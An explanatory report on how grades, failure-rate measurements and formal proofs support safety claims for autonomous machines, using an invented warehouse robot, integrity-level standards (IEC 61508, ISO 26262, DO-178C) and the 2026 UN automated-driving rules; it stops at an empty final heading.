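# Scores, Maturity Levels and Formal Proofs as Evidence for the Safety of Autonomous Machines

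## Safety claims about autonomous machines and the evidence offered for them

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Engineers call it an embodied system if it also senses and acts in the physical world, as robots, drones and driverless cars do. An embodied system's mistakes can injure people, so its maker has to support a safety claim, which is a statement that the system, used under specified conditions, keeps a particular risk below a specified level. This is becoming a legal requirement for road vehicles. Under a UN regulation that UN News (2026) described in June, manufacturers must demonstrate that their automated driving systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human.

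Manufacturers support safety claims about autonomous machines with grades from maturity models, measurements such as failure rates, and mathematical proofs. Each type of evidence addresses a different question, and a manufacturer may have strong evidence on one question but none on the others.

### What "safe" means

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide for the committees that write safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Because every product carries some risk, the guide treats the everyday sense of "safe", that nothing can go wrong, as a misunderstanding. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A risk is tolerable if society, given its current values, accepts it in that context. Designers reduce risk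 by changing the design, adding guards and informing users, and the risk that remains is called residual risk.

Anyone who calls a machine safe is relying on an acceptance criterion, the threshold that evidence must meet before anyone accepts the risk. The word is of little use until they state that criterion. ISO/IEC advise against using "safe" or "safety" as an adjective where it adds no information, and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

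A machine's failure rate alone does not show how often it injures people. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) traces how a hazard leads to harm, using the example of a car and a pedestrian. A collision is possible wherever cars drive in public traffic, but the hazard stays latent until a particular car behaves badly (for example, by failing to slow down) with a pedestrian nearby. Even then, someone may avert the collision. The probability of harm therefore depends on how often the bad behaviour occurs, how long the machine spends where it could hurt someone, and how likely someone or something is to bring the event under control.

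### An invented warehouse robot

The following example and all its numbers are invented. A company runs a fleet of identical mobile robots in warehouses where people also walk. Each robot has a person detector and brakes to a stop when the detector detects someone in the way.

| Quantity | Value in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Speed | 2 m/s |
| Braking | 2.5 m/s² |
| Reaction time before braking starts | 0.2 s |
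| Fleet | 200 robots |
| Use | 6,000 hours per robot per year |
| Target | Fewer than one dangerous failure of person protection per million hours |

A dangerous failure is one that stops a safety function from protecting people when they need it. For example, a robot has failed dangerously if it keeps driving towards a person it should have stopped for, even if the person jumps aside. A robot that halts for a shadow has also malfunctioned, but the failure is not dangerous in this sense.

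The detector is a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers chose the training examples and method, but they did not write the rule it uses to tell a person from a stack of boxes. The braking controller is ordinary software, which a programmer can read line by line.

### The parts of a claim

"Our robots are safe around people" is too vague to check. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a standard for the vocabulary of assurance, defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that sets limits on the value of a clearly defined property, and on the uncertainty about that value, for a stated duration and under stated conditions. For the warehouse robot, the company therefore has to state the system version, the operating conditions, the harm in question, the level of risk and the degree of confidence.

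The version of a machine that a safety claim covers includes more than its software. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to assure robots that learn, ties every claim to a particular configuration, task and environment, because a new tool or a heavier payload can change braking distance. If a maker tested its robot empty and the robot now carries paint tins, the old evidence may no longer apply.

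Engineers call the operating conditions the operational design domain. The term comes from driving automation, where BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines it as the conditions in which a system is specifically designed to function, including restrictions on place, environment and time of day. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that a label such as "indoor operation" is too vague because it omits variables that change the risk. The warehouse company would have to specify conditions such as floor surface, lighting, loads and how close people may come. It would also need to plan for when those conditions no longer hold. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* requires developers of an autonomous vehicle to show that it operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands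 control back to a human driver.

The harm in the invented claim is injury to people, so damaged stock does not count. The level is the target rate in the table. (Conventional safety standards express comparable demands as integrity levels, which set how reliable a safety function must be and how rigorously engineers must develop it.)

Confidence is the easiest part of a safety claim to leave out. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) start from "the inevitability of uncertainty" and argue that people can rarely be certain that a claim about safety or reliability is true, so they should state how sure they are. The invented target includes no confidence level, so an engineer who is 60% sure that the rate is below one per million hours and one who is 99% sure could both report that the robot meets it.

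A safety claim can also fail because the requirements were wrong. NASA's *Product Validation*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, separates verification from validation. Verification compares the product with its written requirements to show that "the product was done right", while validation compares it with what its users need in the place where they will use it, to show that "the right product was done". Suppose the requirements for the warehouse robot mention only people who stand or walk. The robot could pass every verification test and still run into a worker who is kneeling to pick up a dropped label. NASA notes that systems sometimes pass verification and then fail validation.

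### Three kinds of evidence

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) found that testing alone is rarely enough for software that must be very highly dependable. According to the report, the supporting case, a structured argument that connects evidence to a claim, typically combines testing with analysis and inevitably also appeals to the process developers used to build the software. The evidence for autonomous machines falls into roughly the same categories.

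A grade measures how thoroughly people have assessed a system. It comes from a maturity model, a scale of ordered levels with criteria and required evidence for each. *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI* (Darling, Hesu et al., 2026) sketches such a scale for robustness. At level 1, the developers have tried a few scenarios and make informal claims. Level 2 requires documented scenarios that cover the operating conditions they have identified, and level 3 requires systematic testing with quantified bounds on performance. Level 4 adds statistical guarantees, and level 5 adds mathematical proofs about components that together guarantee properties of the whole system. A buyer who saw a level 2 grade for the warehouse robot would know that somebody had listed the situations it is likely to meet and tested them, but the criterion does not include a pass rate.

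Measurements show how well a system performs. For the warehouse robot, the company might record how many people the detector missed in a thousand encounters, or how many dangerous failures the fleet had in a year. Some developers combine several measured properties into a trustworthiness score, a single number meant to summarise how far people should rely on the system. All these figures describe the situations in which the data were collected. They apply to other situations only to the extent that the sample resembles them, and a warehouse full of temporary staff in December may not resemble the one where the robot was tested.

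In a formal proof, an engineer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do, and shows mathematically that a model of the system satisfies it. According to *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), a paper on software in medical devices, a proof covers every execution that the specification admits, not only the inputs that someone tried in testing. Before NASA launched its Deep Space 1 probe, formal analysis of the probe's autonomous control software exposed five timing faults that the developers said testing would have missed. For the warehouse robot, an engineer might prove that whenever the detector reports a person beyond the stopping distance, the robot halts before reaching them. The proof would depend on the reaction time and the braking figure in the table, and a puddle of oil could make the braking figure wrong.

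### Why a grade, an average and a proof do not convert into one another

Measurements, proofs and grades support different kinds of claims. A measurement supports the claim that "the rate of dangerous failures is below *r* per hour, with confidence *c*", which allows for some failures. A proof establishes that "if assumptions *A* hold, every behaviour of model *M* satisfies specification *S*". This allows no exceptions when the assumptions hold, but it does not give a failure rate. A grade means that "assessors found the evidence required for level *k*". It describes the work people did on the system, and its levels have an order but no unit, so level 4 is not twice as safe as level 2.

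Rushby, in *Verification & Assurance*, describes the gap between proofs and failure rates. The top-level requirements for complex systems are usually quantitative. For example, requiring no catastrophic failure in the lifetime of all aeroplanes of one type leads to a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour for flight control. Formal verification concerns correctness, which is absolute. To connect a proof to a failure rate, somebody has to estimate how likely it is that the assumptions hold and that the model matches the machine, and neither estimate is part of the proof. The braking proof for the warehouse robot, for instance, would still be valid if the detector missed every second person.

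An average can hide failures that are concentrated in a few situations. Suppose the detector recognises people in 99.9% of test images. That is a rate per image, while the target is a rate per hour, and the misses may not be random. If they all involve people crouching in dark overalls, the robot will fail each time it meets such a person, even though the 99.9% figure is accurate. ISO/IEC/IEEE call this a systematic failure, one that consistently occurs under particular conditions.

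Grades are harder to interpret as evidence. In *What Is Assurance?*, Rushby calls software "perfect" if it will never fail with respect to the critical claims, and argues that more verification and validation raises the probability that the software is perfect. On this view, a high grade is a reason to be more confident that no relevant fault exists, but it does not give the failure rate if there is a fault. The argument suits a small braking controller much better than a neural network that everybody expects to make some mistakes.

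### Why embodied systems are hard to assure

For many engineered products, testing counts as sufficient evidence. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* that autonomous robots need more, because they depend on sophisticated decision-making software and increasingly work where failures endanger people. Much of the difficulty comes from their surroundings. Nolte and colleagues describe automated vehicles as operating in a practically open world, where developers cannot foresee every scenario at design time. Extreme caution would lower the risk, but the vehicle would hardly go anywhere. Warehouses are more orderly than city streets, but pallets collapse, and people take short cuts and bring visitors. Darling and colleagues list among their unsolved problems how much testing is enough to claim adequate coverage of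 the possible scenarios.

Nobody has a complete written specification for perception. An engineer can state exactly how quickly a robot must brake, but not which patterns in a camera image are a person, which is why developers train a detector. A detector can therefore miss someone even when every part of the robot is working. Nolte and colleagues explain that the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers such cases as functional insufficiencies, separately from electrical and electronic failures. In a specification insufficiency, the specification is incomplete or wrong, as when the requirements for the warehouse robot omit kneeling workers. In a performance insufficiency, the technology is not capable enough for its operational design domain, as when the requirements include kneeling workers but the detector cannot pick them out in poor light. A broken brake cable is not a functional insufficiency,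 because the part itself has failed.

The makers of a robot may retrain its detector or replace its planner long after deployment, and each change produces a system that nobody has tested in exactly that form. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against assuming that evidence stays valid after a material change. This applies to proofs as much as to test results. According to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), a change to a robot's software does not automatically trigger new formal verification, so old proofs can remain on file beside claims they no longer support. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) adds that developers often keep evidence from development separate from evidence gathered in operation, which makes the whole safety argument hard to maintain as the system evolves. After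 an update to the detector, the warehouse company would have to decide how many of the fleet's past hours still count as evidence.

The warehouse robot can usually protect people by standing still, but some other machines cannot. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the examples of a robot that is balancing, one that is carrying a person and one that is holding something hot. Stopping any of these immediately can itself cause an injury, and the right response might be to retreat slowly, put the load down or find a stable support first. "When in doubt, stop" is a short specification that engineers can test and prove things about. When stopping isn't reliably safe, designers have to work out the least risky response for each state the machine might be in before anyone can measure how reliably the machine carries it out.

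## Deriving a safety requirement from a conventional standard

The invented warehouse company wants fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, but a number like that has to be derived. The usual procedure comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. Engineers identify hazards, rate the risks and give each protective function an integrity level. The level determines the failure rate the hardware must achieve and the methods developers should use. ISO 13849 for machinery and ISO 26262 for road vehicles contain similar procedures, as do the aviation documents around DO-178C, which covers airborne software. The approach suits brakes and relays better than software, and it hardly suits neural networks at all.

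### From a hazard to a failure rate

Engineers first draw a boundary around the "equipment under control", which is the machine without its safety systems. Lundteigen (2026) explains in her university lecture notes, *Functional Safety*, that engineers add those systems later, once the analysis has shown what protection the machine needs. She also warns against drawing the boundary too tightly, since nobody can understand the risks of a ship's propeller without considering the engine. For the warehouse robot, the boundary would include the motors, the navigation software and the load.

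Next, people who design, operate and maintain the machine work out what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. One entry on the warehouse company's list would be "robot drives into a person". The company then compares that risk with its acceptance criterion. Suppose (these figures are also invented) that it will accept one serious injury per ten million robot-hours, and that it expects one dangerous failure in ten to injure someone seriously, because people usually step aside. The tolerable rate of dangerous failures is then

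10⁻⁷ injuries per hour ÷ 0.1 injuries per failure = 10⁻⁶ failures per hour.

This is the company's target. The fleet runs for 200 × 6,000 = 1.2 million hours a year, so if it only just met this target, it would have about 1.2 dangerous failures a year and a serious injury roughly every eight years. The "one in ten" is the least certain figure in the calculation. If half of all dangerous failures injured someone, because the aisles are narrow or the workers wear headphones, the same criterion would require a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

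The company now assigns the requirement to a safety function, here "stop before reaching a person in the robot's path". At 2 m/s the robot travels 0.4 m during its reaction time and 0.8 m while braking, so the function must detect people at least 1.2 m away. Lundteigen stresses that a safety integrity level (SIL) belongs to a specific function. The phrase "a SIL 2 robot" is imprecise, because the same robot may have another function at SIL 1 and many with no SIL.

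IEC 61508 has two scales for the safety integrity level (SIL), depending on how often the function has to act. For a function that has to act less than once a year on average, the scale is the probability that it fails when needed, which runs from 10⁻²–10⁻¹ at SIL 1 down to 10⁻⁵–10⁻⁴ at SIL 4. Lundteigen gives the example of a function with a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band. If a dangerous situation arises once a year, the function reduces the accident rate to one in 200 years.

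A robot that meets people all day operates in what the standard calls high-demand mode, where the scale is dangerous failures per hour. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that this rate is equivalent to the hazard rate in this mode. The company can therefore look up its 10⁻⁶ directly in the table below, which lists the IEC 61508 bands beside the performance levels (PL) of ISO 13849. Each band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one.

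| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | – | PL a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | PL b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | PL c |
| **10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ (the invented target)** | **SIL 2** | **PL d** |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | – |

A target of "fewer than one per million hours" only just qualifies as SIL 2, and exactly one per million hours would be SIL 1. The limit applies to the whole function. According to Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)*, engineers add up the rates of all the components in the chain, and the sum must stay below the maximum. If the robot's camera electronics fail dangerously at 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, its controller at 1 × 10⁻⁷ and its brakes at 3 × 10⁻⁷, the hardware accounts for 8 × 10⁻⁷ of the company's 10⁻⁶ limit.

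### The same target on other scales

Machine builders can reach a level without calculating an injury rate. Under ISO 13849 they answer three questions, each with two possible answers: whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard seldom or often, and whether they could avoid the harm. A collision with the warehouse robot could be serious, and people are often nearby. If they can usually get out of the way, the required level is PL d, which matches the company's target. If they can't, it is PL e, and the permitted failure rate is ten times lower. (A performance level also depends on the structure of the circuit and how well it detects its own faults, so a low failure rate is not enough by itself.)

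Carmakers rate each hazardous event on three scales: severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal), exposure from E0 to E4, and controllability from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains that these ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorous and how independent the development and assurance work must be. If none of the three ratings is zero, adding their digits gives the level. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

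ISO 26262 does not apply to warehouse robots, but it offers a useful comparison. Severe injuries that people would probably survive (S2), daily exposure (E4) and poor controllability (C3) add up to 9, which corresponds to ASIL C. The hardware target for ASIL C is below 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, ten times stricter than the company's target. If assessors instead judged that nearly everyone could avoid the robot, the controllability rating would be C1 and the requirement would drop two levels to ASIL A, which has no numerical hardware target.

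In aviation, engineers start from the worst effect that a software failure could have on the aircraft.

| DO-178C level | Worst effect | Usual probability limit per flight hour | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | Every statement and decision, and the independent effect of each condition |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | Every statement |
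| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | No requirement |
| E | None | None | No requirement |

The probabilities come from guidance on aircraft systems and apply to failures of a whole system. DO-178C sets no failure rate for the software itself. The company's target of 10⁻⁶ would be low enough for a "major" failure but too high for a "hazardous" one. Aviation's hazardous category includes failures that kill a small number of people on board, so a robot that could kill a worker would arguably belong at level B, and the company's target would again be ten times too high. The same number therefore looks adequate under IEC 61508 and weak under two other schemes, partly because the schemes classify harm differently and partly because the company chose its own acceptance criterion.

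### Numbers for hardware, methods for software

These standards treat random hardware failures and systematic failures differently. Brakes wear out at a rate that engineers can estimate from field data, and a second brake helps because the two will rarely fail together. A programming mistake is present in all 200 robots and takes effect whenever its trigger occurs, so a second computer running the same program would fail with the first. According to *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018), the standards recommend techniques such as fault tolerance against random hardware failures, and static analysis, testing and formal methods against systematic ones.

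For software, then, an integrity level is mostly a list of things to do. Under the 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), an assessor should be able to trace any piece of code, design or test back to a safety requirement. The assessor must also be independent of the developers. Another person is enough at SIL 1, but SIL 4 requires a separate organisation.

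The guide also quotes an informal scale of rigour from the standard. R1 has few or no objective acceptance criteria and includes black-box testing based on judgement. R2 has objective criteria, such as a measured level of test coverage, and R3 uses systematic reasoning, such as formal proof. The suggested minimum is R1 at SIL 1 and 2, R2 where available at SIL 3, and the highest rigour available at SIL 4. The warehouse robot's function is at SIL 2, so its developers could meet this suggestion with tests chosen by judgement, while the hardware engineers have to account for failure probabilities as small as 10⁻⁷.

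The computer scientist Peter Ladkin considers the arrangement disastrous. In *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508* (2010), he points out that the standard defines software integrity levels as rates of dangerous failure but never requires anyone to demonstrate them, because testing for long enough to demonstrate such low rates is rarely feasible. He also knows of no reliable evidence that the recommended methods alone produce software of the required quality. Some companies can document how good their code is, but their results also depend on company culture and on keeping the same staff.

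The standard has a reasonable defence. Lundteigen notes that failure probabilities leave out some kinds of failure and give engineers little guidance on how to write software or organise their work. An integrity level specifies how much effort the risk deserves. This defence seems right, and it is better to demand careful work than a number nobody can check. But "SIL 2 software" describes the care that went into the program, and a customer should not conclude from it that the program fails less than once in a million hours.

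### What the standards say about formal methods

Formal methods could narrow this gap, because a proof is about the software itself and not only the process that produced it. IEC 61508 encourages but does not require them. According to *Embedded Software Development and Verification to IEC 61508 with Formal Methods*, a page from Escher Technologies, which sells verification tools, the 2010 edition recommends formal specification, design and proof at SIL 2 and 3, and highly recommends them at SIL 4. That edition also lets developers do less module testing if they have used suitable formal methods. For the warehouse robot at SIL 2, a proof about the braking controller would be recommended but not required.

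This choice was contested. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020) reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a draft standard in 1989 requiring formal specification and verification of safety-critical software, and kept the requirement in the full version of 1997. A later issue of the standard pointed buyers to civil standards instead. According to the same history, major European companies "repeatedly frustrated attempts" to make formal methods mandatory at SIL 4 in IEC 61508. Cost is one likely reason, since *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) reports that industry considers formal methods difficult to apply and associates them with higher costs. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) proposes that organisations without the expertise buy it from specialists.

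A mandate would also have needed a clearer definition of "formal methods". Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, imagines a summer intern who uses a theorem prover to show that a design meets its requirements, and asks whether the company has now used formal methods. The intern may have misunderstood the requirements, or the product may differ from the design she checked. Ladkin counts hundreds of formal methods and proposes requiring developers to state which ones they used and which properties of the software they established.

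IEC has since moved some way in this direction. *Proposal for Improving the Applicability of Formal Methods in the Functional Safety* (2015) found that the 2010 edition did not require anyone to check safety requirements for consistency or completeness, and called for a technical specification on how to do it. IEC (2024) published a specification on formal methods, conceding that developers can use the methods recommended in the 2010 edition and still produce software prone to run-time failures. The specification describes techniques that rule out many of these failures.

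The 2024 specification is built around "assurance points". Each consists of two items, such as a requirement and a program, and a provable property relating them. This is far more informative than a tick beside "formal methods" on a checklist. For the warehouse robot, the items might be the requirement "halt within 1.2 m of detecting a person" and the source code of the braking controller, and the property would be that the code fulfils the requirement.

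In aviation, DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C published in December 2011, allows developers to use formal analysis as evidence for some verification objectives that they would otherwise meet by review or testing. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* gives the example of unit proof, in which a proof about one small part of a program replaces the tests of that part. Any formal method used this way must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. Developers must also justify their assumptions, and they still have to run some tests on the real hardware, because a proof about source code does not show that the processor will execute the code correctly.

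### What a learned component breaks

A conventional developer could follow all of this for the braking controller but would have more trouble with the person detector. In the late 2010s, Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki examined how the requirements of ISO 26262 apply to machine learning. They argued that a training set is an incomplete specification, and that many of the standard's software techniques assume ordinary program code. The standard has since had a second edition, but recent work still describes the same mismatch.

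The first problem is traceability. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that a network's intended behaviour emerges from training rather than from written requirements, and that people cannot interpret its numerical weights. An assessor can ask which requirement a line of the robot's braking code serves, but cannot ask this of one of the detector's weights, because no single weight is responsible for recognising kneeling people. Reading the detector's code does not help, because the rule for recognising a person is in the weights.

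Code coverage, the measure in the last column of the aviation table, is almost meaningless for a neural network. In ordinary software, low coverage is a useful warning because the report will show, for example, that no test has ever triggered the emergency branch of the braking controller. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. For the warehouse robot, one photograph of an empty aisle could be enough.

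The most serious mismatch concerns the source of harm. Salako and Muhammad describe ISO 26262 as fault-oriented because it deals with hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Functional insufficiencies, such as a working detector that misses someone, fall under ISO 21448 instead. A calculation based on faults can therefore leave out much of the risk. Suppose that each warehouse robot has to stop for someone ten times an hour, and that its detector misses one such encounter in 100,000. Even with this impressive detector, the robot would fail dangerously 10⁻⁴ times per hour, a hundred times the target. After hardware failures, only 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of the allowance remains, so the detector could miss no more than one encounter in 50 million. The company could add up its hardware failure rates correctly, follow the recommended methods for the rest of its software,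 and still far exceed its target failure rate.

Lundteigen reads the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, as not permitting artificial intelligence in safety functions. The standard explicitly marks AI as "not recommended" only for correcting faults, from SIL 2 upwards. Her broader case rests on properties the standard expects of safety software, including a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. She accepts that a trained system might handle situations its designers had not foreseen, but it may also behave unexpectedly if its training data were incomplete. The warehouse company could avoid the issue by assigning the stopping function to a conventional laser scanner that halts the robot for any object in range. Its engineers could specify and trace that function, though the robot would also stop for every stray box.

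ISO 26262 is also harder to apply to driverless vehicles because its controllability rating depends heavily on the driver. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) argue in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that the controllability classes presuppose an attentive driver and so cannot apply directly without one. This is slightly too strong, since the standard also counts the reactions of other people involved, such as a pedestrian who jumps clear. But the argument holds for a steering failure on an empty road, where only a driver could have helped.

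Shinde and colleagues propose a supplementary rating called transferability, which measures how reliably a vehicle can hand control to a fallback system and reach a low-risk state in time. Engineers would inject faults, record how often the fallback succeeds in specified conditions, and base the rating on the lower confidence bound of the success rate. They would then compare the result with the performance claimed in the design. For example, a plan to pull over onto the hard shoulder may look excellent in the design but fail wherever the shoulder is blocked. Shinde and colleagues leave the thresholds between classes for others to calibrate, so the rating cannot yet replace controllability in assigning an ASIL.

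Another way to accommodate learned components is to assign them a lower integrity level. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve et al., 2026) describes self-driving systems that combine braking and steering at ASIL D with perception at ASIL B. Perception, the hardest part to specify, therefore has the less demanding level.

Aviation regulators are also starting at the lower levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European regulator, EASA, will at first accept only applications in which no learned component is at level A or B. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose this function as a low-risk trial at level D. The pilot can ignore a bad suggestion, whereas nobody reviews the warehouse robot's detections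 before it decides whether to brake.

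## Standards and regulations written for autonomous machines

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so a carmaker could follow it and still sell a car whose fully working cameras fail to detect pedestrians. Standards bodies and regulators have since written documents for machines that perceive and decide for themselves. Most of these require the maker to argue that the machine is safe enough, and in many cases an outsider reviews the argument. They set no failure rate and prescribe few tests.

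Standards, regulations and guidance differ in legal force. A standard from ISO or UL is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it compulsory. In the EU, a product that follows a standard listed in the Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. A regulation binds manufacturers directly once it applies. Guidance explains how to comply but adds no duties.

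### Voluntary standards for road vehicles

ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. If the standard applied to the invented warehouse robot, a worker kneeling in its path would be an unknown hazardous scenario until somebody thought of it or a robot nearly hit someone. Engineers could then change the design and test the result. They look for other unknown scenarios with methods such as long test drives and randomised simulation. Finally, they argue that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion. The developer chooses that criterion and derives a validation target from it, such as a number of test hours without a particular kind of event.

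Three other documents cover related ground.

| Document | What the developer must show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | The limits of a working system, and foreseeable misuse, create no unreasonable risk | Scenario analysis, tests of known hazards, a search for unknown ones |
| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | The whole autonomous product is acceptably safe | A safety case that addresses a long list of topics |
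| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors by AI components create no unreasonable risk | An argument about requirements, training data, tests and monitoring |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | An automated driving system is safe enough to use on the road | Design measures and test results, collected in a safety case |

None of the four sets a failure rate. UL 4600 is the most explicit about who judges, since it requires an assessor independent of the developers. The assessor checks whether the safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) is complete and well supported, but the product doesn't have to pass a road test. Because developers also define their own acceptable risk, two products that conform to UL 4600 may have quite different accident rates.

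The letters PAS and TS in the last two names stand for "publicly available specification" and "technical specification". Both need less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard, and ISO uses them for subjects where practice is still changing.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted two sets of rules for vehicles that drive themselves, because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also accommodates countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

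Under both UN Regulation No. 185 and the global technical regulation on automated driving systems, a manufacturer must demonstrate that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the required safety case as a set of claims, arguments and evidence. A type-approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185, and a designated assessor may do so under the global regulation, depending on the country.

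The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning company processes for handling safety from design to the end of a vehicle's life. Auditors examine these processes and can establish from them that the company investigates incidents and controls its software releases, but not how often the vehicle crashes.

The rules combine simulation, track tests and real-world tests as evidence about the vehicle itself, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulations. UN News adds that simulators and other test environments must meet credibility criteria. This matters because a simulator with unrealistically visible pedestrians would make any detector look better than it is.

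Manufacturers' obligations under the draft continue after sale. In comments to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) said that manufacturers must promptly notify authorities of critical occurrences, follow up with short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodically report wider trends. Each vehicle also carries a recorder for safety-relevant data.

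Under the rules, a system cannot rely on modifying itself through real-time learning, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Bennett Jones. A manufacturer can still use a neural network that it trained before release.

The draft global regulation sets no required accident rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the draft contains no single "bright-line performance metric". Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. His remarks are in the session reports that accompany GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026).

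The treaty notification that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force at the end of that period, about 30 January 2027. It will not bind countries that have objected or have declared that they will not apply it from that date. UN News gave an earlier estimate in June, when it expected the regulation to enter into force in roughly a month.

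The global regulation applies to manufacturers only through national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the treaty is expected to start incorporating some or all of the text, and a country that decides it cannot do so notifies the World Forum why. China told a UN working party in January that its own regulation builds on the draft but adds more detailed provisions. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance for automated driving, including a proposed chapter on safety cases.

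Drafters are already working to correct Regulation No. 185. In a September 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), British officials found that some requirements had no assessment provisions and some assessment provisions had no matching requirement. They asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section. The mismatch is awkward for a manufacturer preparing a safety case, because the regulation may require something without indicating how an authority will check it.

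Japan has raised the separate problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Such a model may cope flexibly with unusual traffic, but after a crash investigators may be unable to reproduce the failure or find its cause. The second phase of UN work will consider whether these systems need their own requirements.

### The competent and careful human driver

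Nobody can look up the accident rate of a competent and careful driver, because national crash statistics cover everyone, including people who are drunk, exhausted or reading messages. In an invented example, drivers in a city cause 10 injury crashes per million kilometres, and careless drivers account for 10% of the distance and 40% of the crashes. The other drivers cause 6 crashes in 0.9 million kilometres, or about 6.7 per million. An automated taxi with 8 crashes per million kilometres would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the careful ones.

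A manufacturer therefore has to decide what the comparison means. The draft guidance distinguishes approaches based on a reference driver from those based on behaviour. A reference driver can be a mathematical model. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule on automated lane keeping, includes a model of a driver who starts braking 0.75 seconds after perceiving a risk. Engineers run the model and the automated system through the same scenario and compare the results. They can also use data on real drivers, though they then have to choose which drivers to include. With a behavioural approach, they would list what a careful driver does, such as slowing down beside parked cars that may hide a child, and check that the vehicle does the same.

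These methods can disagree about the same vehicle. A system with very fast reactions might beat the modelled driver in every emergency but fail a behavioural check because it drives past schools too quickly. Under an amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers may combine approaches, and no single approach is presumed better. Manufacturers should explain how they interpret the concept and take national differences into account. The guidance introduces no new obligations. The working group planned to send it to the World Forum in November 2026 for adoption in March 2027.

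Consumer Reports accepts comparison with a human driver as a general concept but considers it insufficient without objective criteria. It argues that NHTSA should specify how to measure equivalence if it ever adopts the comparison. This criticism seems right, because a manufacturer that may choose among several definitions of a careful driver has an incentive to choose the one its vehicle can match, and the guidance relies on the authority to notice this.

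### The European Union's indicative fatality rate

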